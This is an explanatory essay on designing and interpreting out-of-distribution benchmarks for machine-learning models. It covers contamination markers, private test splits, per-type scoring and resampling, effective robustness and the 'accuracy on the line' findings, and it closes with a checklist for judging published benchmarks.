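A marker string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's builder puts in every test file so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. Adding one takes almost no effort, but *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that few benchmarks have done so. MMLU, MATH, HellaSwag and ARC (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) all lack one. A marker also doesn't help if a developer ignores it or if someone copies a question without it.

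*AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same 28-character marker in its public files and in every private item. If a model reproduces the marker, the organisers have to find out whether the developer had access to the public files before they can conclude that the private items leaked. Using a different marker in the private items would make this much easier.

Limiting submissions reduces how much a team can inflate its score by submitting many entries and keeping the best. A server can accept one entry per team each month and round the scores so that teams can't tune for improvements smaller than the standard error. The monthly limit also slows down honest researchers, and a team can get around it by using several accounts.

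### Secrecy against outside scrutiny

The strongest argument against keeping test images private comes from NINCO's history. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than half of Places and Species was mislabelled, and they could do so only because they had access to the images. If those sets had been private, researchers would have kept trying to reduce "misses" that were correct answers.

Keeping test items private can also turn out to have been unnecessary. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, compared 47 model configurations on public and private items. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public items, although the organisers needed the private items to check this.

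In other cases, the private items exposed inflated scores. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports on a contest for language models in which a widely shared entry scored 0.856 on the public items and 0.832 on the private ones. The writer's best private score, 0.860, came from a model that scored 0.844 on the public items, so choosing by public score would have discarded it. The public scores ranked these two models in the wrong order, though the differences are small and some may be due to chance.

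A gap between public and private scores is harder to interpret when nearly every model has one, because the public tasks may simply be easier. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, all but one model scored higher on the 500 public tasks than on the 500 private ones, by up to 9.6 points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open models. This difference is more suspicious because easier tasks should help both groups. The researchers treat it as a reason to investigate, not as proof of memorisation, which seems right.

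A good compromise is to split the items at random before release, publish one half, and have a few independent reviewers check the labels of the other half under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can then estimate the error rate from the public half, and because the split is random, a large gap between the halves is meaningful.

### Replacement and expiry

Private test questions eventually leak, so a builder needs replacements. *NitiBench+* has a private test of 500 questions and another 672 in reserve to replace them if they leak. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a benchmark whose makers use the same procedure to build each edition from six months of new research papers. Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable unless someone reruns the older models, which may no longer be available.

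For an OOD benchmark, the reserve should contain new outlier types as well as new items. This makes replacing the test a lot of work, because a builder who wants three editions of 30 types each has to find 90 types at the start.

The builder should also decide in advance when to retire an edition of the test. Reasonable triggers would be a fixed date, a model that reproduces private items, a gap between public and private scores too large to be due to chance, or evidence that developers have begun training on the test's outlier types. A retired edition no longer needs to be secret, so the builder can publish all of it and let others check the labels behind the old scores.

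## Scoring the results and deciding what they show

A model that gets 70% of answers right on each of five outlier types has the same mean score as one that gets 95%, 95%, 95%, 65% and 0%. The mean doesn't show that the second model gets every answer wrong on one type. The recall of MOOD's guard model varied almost as widely between types.

The mean score across outlier types is a fair summary if the types are a random sample of those that matter and a failure is about equally harmful on each. The worst score matters more when someone can choose the type. A person who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot will keep using whatever phrasing works, so the protection a safety filter gives depends largely on the type it handles worst.

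If the builder knows roughly how common each type is and how much a failure costs, a weighted mean is better than either:

expected harm = sum over types of (share of outliers × failure rate × cost of a failure)

Suppose the first three types each make up 30% of the outliers in use, the fourth 9% and the fifth 1%. Count each failure as a loss of 1 unit on the first four types and 10 units on the fifth. The average loss per outlier is then 0.18 units for the uneven model and 0.33 for the even one. If a failure on the fifth type counts as 100 units, the averages are 1.08 and 0.60. The two models have the same average loss when a failure on the fifth type counts as about 32 units, so the user only needs to judge whether the real loss is above or below that.

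Users will weight outlier types differently, so a benchmark should always publish the full table of results by type, with the number of items in each. Anyone can then calculate the other summaries.

Reporting item counts is especially important for worst-type scores, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on all of 30 types. Its worst measured score will average about 57% with 50 items per type and about 66% with 500. Worst-type scores from benchmarks of different sizes therefore aren't comparable.

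A model can also look better than it is if researchers choose it by its accuracy on very small groups. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), accuracy averaged over groups was much higher on the validation data than on the test data. The validation data had only two minority examples, so a model could get both right by luck. If ten versions of a model each guess between two answers, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both examples right.

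### Resampling by type

A score is uncertain because the benchmark includes only some outlier types and a limited number of items from each. For a single type with n items and accuracy p, the standard error from sampling items is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 items at 50% accuracy, that is 2.2 percentage points, so accuracy on an unlimited supply of such items is probably between 46% and 54%. This range doesn't apply to types that the benchmark leaves out.

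With 500 items per type, sampling error from the items gives the uneven model's mean of 70% a standard error of only about 0.5 points. But its scores on the five types have a standard deviation of 41 points, so if the types are a random sample, the mean has a standard error of 41/√5, or about 18 points.

Resampling by type turns this into an interval. A program draws five types at random, with replacement, from the five in the test, so one type may come up twice and another not at all. It includes every item of each drawn type, calculates the mean, and repeats the process thousands of times. For the uneven model, the middle 95% of these means runs from 32% to 95%. Resampling the 2,500 items individually would give about 68% to 72%, because nearly every resample would contain about 500 items of each type.

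For the even model, every draw of types gives exactly 70%. The program can also resample the items within each drawn type to include the uncertainty they add, but it can't produce a type that isn't in the test. With only five types, the interval is a rough guide at best, and the earlier bound on unseen types is a useful check. When comparing two models, the program should use the same draws for both and record the difference between their scores, since a type that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

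*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tests vision-language models on misleading correlations, follows the same principle. It splits its data into training and test sets by type of correlation, so the test set contains only types absent from training.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

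### Effective robustness

A model can do well on outliers simply because it is more accurate in general, as ResNet-50 was on ImageNet-C. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Here β is the OOD accuracy expected from reference models without special robustness training. Taori and colleagues estimate it by fitting a straight line to the logits of the accuracies, log(p/(1 − p)), which spread out accuracies near 100%.

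Suppose a line fitted to the reference models predicts 60% OOD accuracy for a model with 85% in-distribution accuracy. If the model scores 68%, its effective robustness is 8 points. If the line has a slope of 2, it predicts 70% for a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, so the same 68% would be 2 points below the prediction.

Positive effective robustness doesn't make a method useful, because the method may lower both in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes in a model. Networks trained to resist deliberately deceptive images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of small changes between video frames. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so most users would have been better off with the original networks.

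Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Robustness to synthetic distortions was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs. This is a good reason to be cautious about using ImageNet-C or LAION-C to predict failures in use. Only training on more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Three of the best models trained this way had an effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, had −0.23 points.

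The method also requires reference models whose accuracies follow a line. On ImageNet-A, networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance, and accuracy rises steeply among networks better than ResNet-50. The trend bends there because the photographs were filtered using ResNet-50. If a single line were fitted to all the models, their effective robustness values would mostly reflect this filtering.

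### Models with different training data

A difference in training data can produce the whole 8-point gain. Suppose the reference models trained on ImageNet and the new model trained on captioned web images. They all score 85% on ImageNet, but its photographs are somewhat unfamiliar to the new model. The new model's score therefore understates its accuracy on the kind of data it trained on, and the prediction of 60% is too low.

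*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of in-distribution test can reverse which models look more robust. The paper compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC15M, a dataset of captioned web photographs. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models did when the test came from YFCC.

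Their solution is to use both tests, with accuracies x and y, and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(expected OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

Suppose w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5 and b is −0.56. A reference model with 85% on ImageNet and 55% on the web test has an expected OOD accuracy of 60%. The new model also gets 85% on ImageNet but 71% on the web test, which raises its expected accuracy to 68% and reduces its effective robustness to zero.

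The adjustment had much the same effect on real models. The table gives effective robustness, in points, averaged over four OOD tests. OpenCLIP is a set of public CLIP models, and WiSE-FT fine-tunes CLIP and then blends the fine-tuned network with the original.

| Models | ImageNet test only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
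| OpenCLIP, YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |
| WiSE-FT, LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look because those models were used to fit the plane, which pulls their averages towards zero. The OpenCLIP models were not used in the fit, and almost all of their advantage disappeared too, but the LAION versions were still 7.49 points above expectation on ImageNet-R. The WiSE-FT models kept more than half of their gain, although Shi and colleagues aren't sure what counts as the training distribution of a blended network.

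An adjusted value of zero doesn't make the model less accurate. Someone choosing a model to use may only need to know that it scores 68%, whatever the reason for the score. The adjustment matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method would also help on other data.

The method requires test sets that match each model's training data, so it is little use for models whose data are secret. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their OOD tests may be less OOD for web-trained models than for ordinary classifiers. The experiments that removed drawings from CLIP's training data suggest that this is a serious problem for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

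### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness assumes that in-distribution accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models trained on five datasets, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They found a close relation for many shifts, including these (R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for):

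| Training data | OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs of the same classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A repeat of ImageNet's collection process | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, accuracy in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
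| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

More training data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but hardly ever off it.

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Two classes form round clouds of points with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ separates them. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ. It also moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction Δ. The two accuracies are then related as follows:

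Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/|θ|)

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the distance between a cloud's centre and the classifier's boundary, in standard deviations. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero, leaving a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, for example, a classifier with 95% in-distribution accuracy gets about 87.5% OOD.

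The last term is no longer negligible if the shift affects a feature the classifier relies on. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If the test photographs show cows on a beach, accuracy falls most for the models that rely most on grass, and those may have been the most accurate on the original photographs.

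Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital. CIFAR-10 with added Gaussian noise had an R² of only 0.44. The R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs, as their theory predicts.

If the fit is as close as an R² of 0.996, the OOD test ranks the models almost exactly as the ordinary test does. It still measures how far accuracy drops, but it is little help in choosing between models.

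### Subsets where better models do worse

Two papers challenge the view that accuracy on the line is a good sign. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most leading domain generalization benchmarks don't change the misleading correlations that models learn. For example, if cows stand on grass in both the training and test photographs, a model that relies on grass to recognize cows will do well on the test. The paper derives conditions under which a shift does reveal such reliance. Under those conditions, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation.

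This objection is convincing when the benchmarks are used to judge methods that remove shortcuts. It is weaker against the benchmarks in general, because a system that will only ever encounter cows on grass can be properly tested without images of cows on beaches.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD items each model got right. They then used a program to search for a subset of these items, of a given size, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

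For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over the whole test but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. In other datasets, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower ranged from 6% of the images in a collection of drawings to about half of the items in a set of online comments. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. On the items that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

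The 77% is easy to misread, though, because a few items can reverse the relation for a large subset. Imagine a test with 100 items:

| Items | Weaker model, correct | Stronger model, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 10 | 20 |
| 67 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| All 100 | 75 | 82 |

Without the first 23 items, the weaker model outscores the stronger one by 65 to 62. The relation is reversed on the remaining 77% of the test, but only because of the last ten items.

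It is also unclear how much of the reversal in the real data comes from shortcuts. Mislabelled items could contribute, since they penalise better models, as in the ImageNet outlier sets. The researchers' check on the hardest items doesn't fully rule this out, because weak models will match many wrong labels by accident. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative. The X-ray subset did have more patients with a certain group of pleural conditions, which supports the shortcut explanation, but the difference was small (68% against 61%). Having radiologists re-read a few hundred images from the subset would help settle this.

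In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the usual positive correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of items. In the conference abstract, they write "can be", which fits the evidence better.

The reversal didn't appear in vision-language models that had no training on these tasks. Their correlations on the selected subsets were still between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against treating this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data. Either way, a benchmark builder can't reuse the published subsets as a hard test for foundation models.

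These exceptions also limit estimates of OOD accuracy made without labels. One method uses how often pairs of models agree, which tends to follow the same line as accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that misleading correlations bend this line into a moon shape and that agreement lies above accuracy, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high. *ODP-Bench* found that current prediction methods worked fairly well except on groups with strong misleading correlations, where they failed. Labelled outliers are therefore still necessary where estimates are most likely to be wrong.

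### General ability and rankings

A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) mentions MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which current methods score about 99.87%. Researchers consider that benchmark solved, but this does not show that computers can read any handwriting.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark can measure general ability, because every dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context. It compares such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. By the same reasoning, adding outlier types to a benchmark would not make it a measure of general ability. Raji and colleagues don't dispute that benchmarks are useful,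 but they reject using them to support claims about "visual understanding" or "language understanding" in general.

A benchmark might still show which of two models is better. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, while absolute scores don't. His best example is ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but was designed to differ from it as much as possible in other ways. When researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

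Hardt and Raji's team can both be right, since a benchmark can compare models reliably without measuring general ability. But ImageNot shows only that a good design is still good after retraining on new data. For an OOD benchmark, we need evidence that a trained network keeps its rank on inputs unlike its training data. Miller and colleagues' results are better evidence of this, though Camelyon17 shows that it doesn't always happen. Rankings of OOD detectors seem even less stable, since they often change with the type of outlier.

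Hardt doubts that rankings are as stable for models trained on the web, because one model may have had more training relevant to the test than another. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this proposal with a method that prepares models for a task without separate training data. After this preparation, the rankings on two sets of maths problems agreed much more closely. An OOD benchmark can use this approach only with ordinary items, to even out the models' familiarity with the task, because the outlier types must stay out of training.

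He also points out that combining many tasks into one ranking makes the result sensitive to irrelevant changes. Suppose model A beats model B on two outlier types and loses on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two types and finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2.00 while B's stays at 1.67, which puts B ahead even though neither model's answers have changed. Averaging accuracies instead of ranks avoids this particular problem.

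Hardt remains critical of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), published with his new book on the subject, reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

### Scores and failures in use

The most direct evidence for an OOD benchmark would come from comparing models' scores with their later failures in use. The studies that use images from new hospitals, cameras and years come fairly close, because a real system could have received those images. But the researchers tested stored images, so the results don't include the effect of staff who catch a model's mistakes or trust it too much.

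Even so, ordinary accuracy does not always predict out-of-distribution accuracy. It predicted accuracy on satellite photographs from later years very well, but accuracy on tissue images from another hospital very poorly. In Stanford HAI's article, Salaudeen warns against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

A small local test may be more useful than any published score. If a hospital labels 100 tissue images from different patients, the margin of error is about 10 points for a model with 50% accuracy and about 4 points for one with 95%. Those margins are small enough to distinguish the best and worst Camelyon17 models, which looked identical on their original test. A test of this size would not reveal failures that occur once in a thousand patients.

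### A checklist for a published benchmark

Without answers to the first two questions, a score is almost impossible to interpret. The others mainly affect how far to trust it.

- For which training data are the test items OOD, and does that include the training data of the models in the results?
- How many clearly different outlier types are there, and how did the builders choose them?
- What evidence, apart from low scores, suggests that the types are new to the models?
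- How well do people, or models that have practised on these types, do on the same items?
- How many labels turned out to be wrong when someone checked a random sample?
- Did anyone use the test's items or outlier types for training, tuning or choosing a model?
- Are there results for every type, with item counts and an interval from resampling by type?
- If the test is for detectors, how many harmless but unusual inputs do they flag at the chosen threshold?
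- If the paper claims a gain in robustness, which reference models and in-distribution tests is the gain relative to?
- Has anyone compared the scores with failures in use, or at least with results at a new site?
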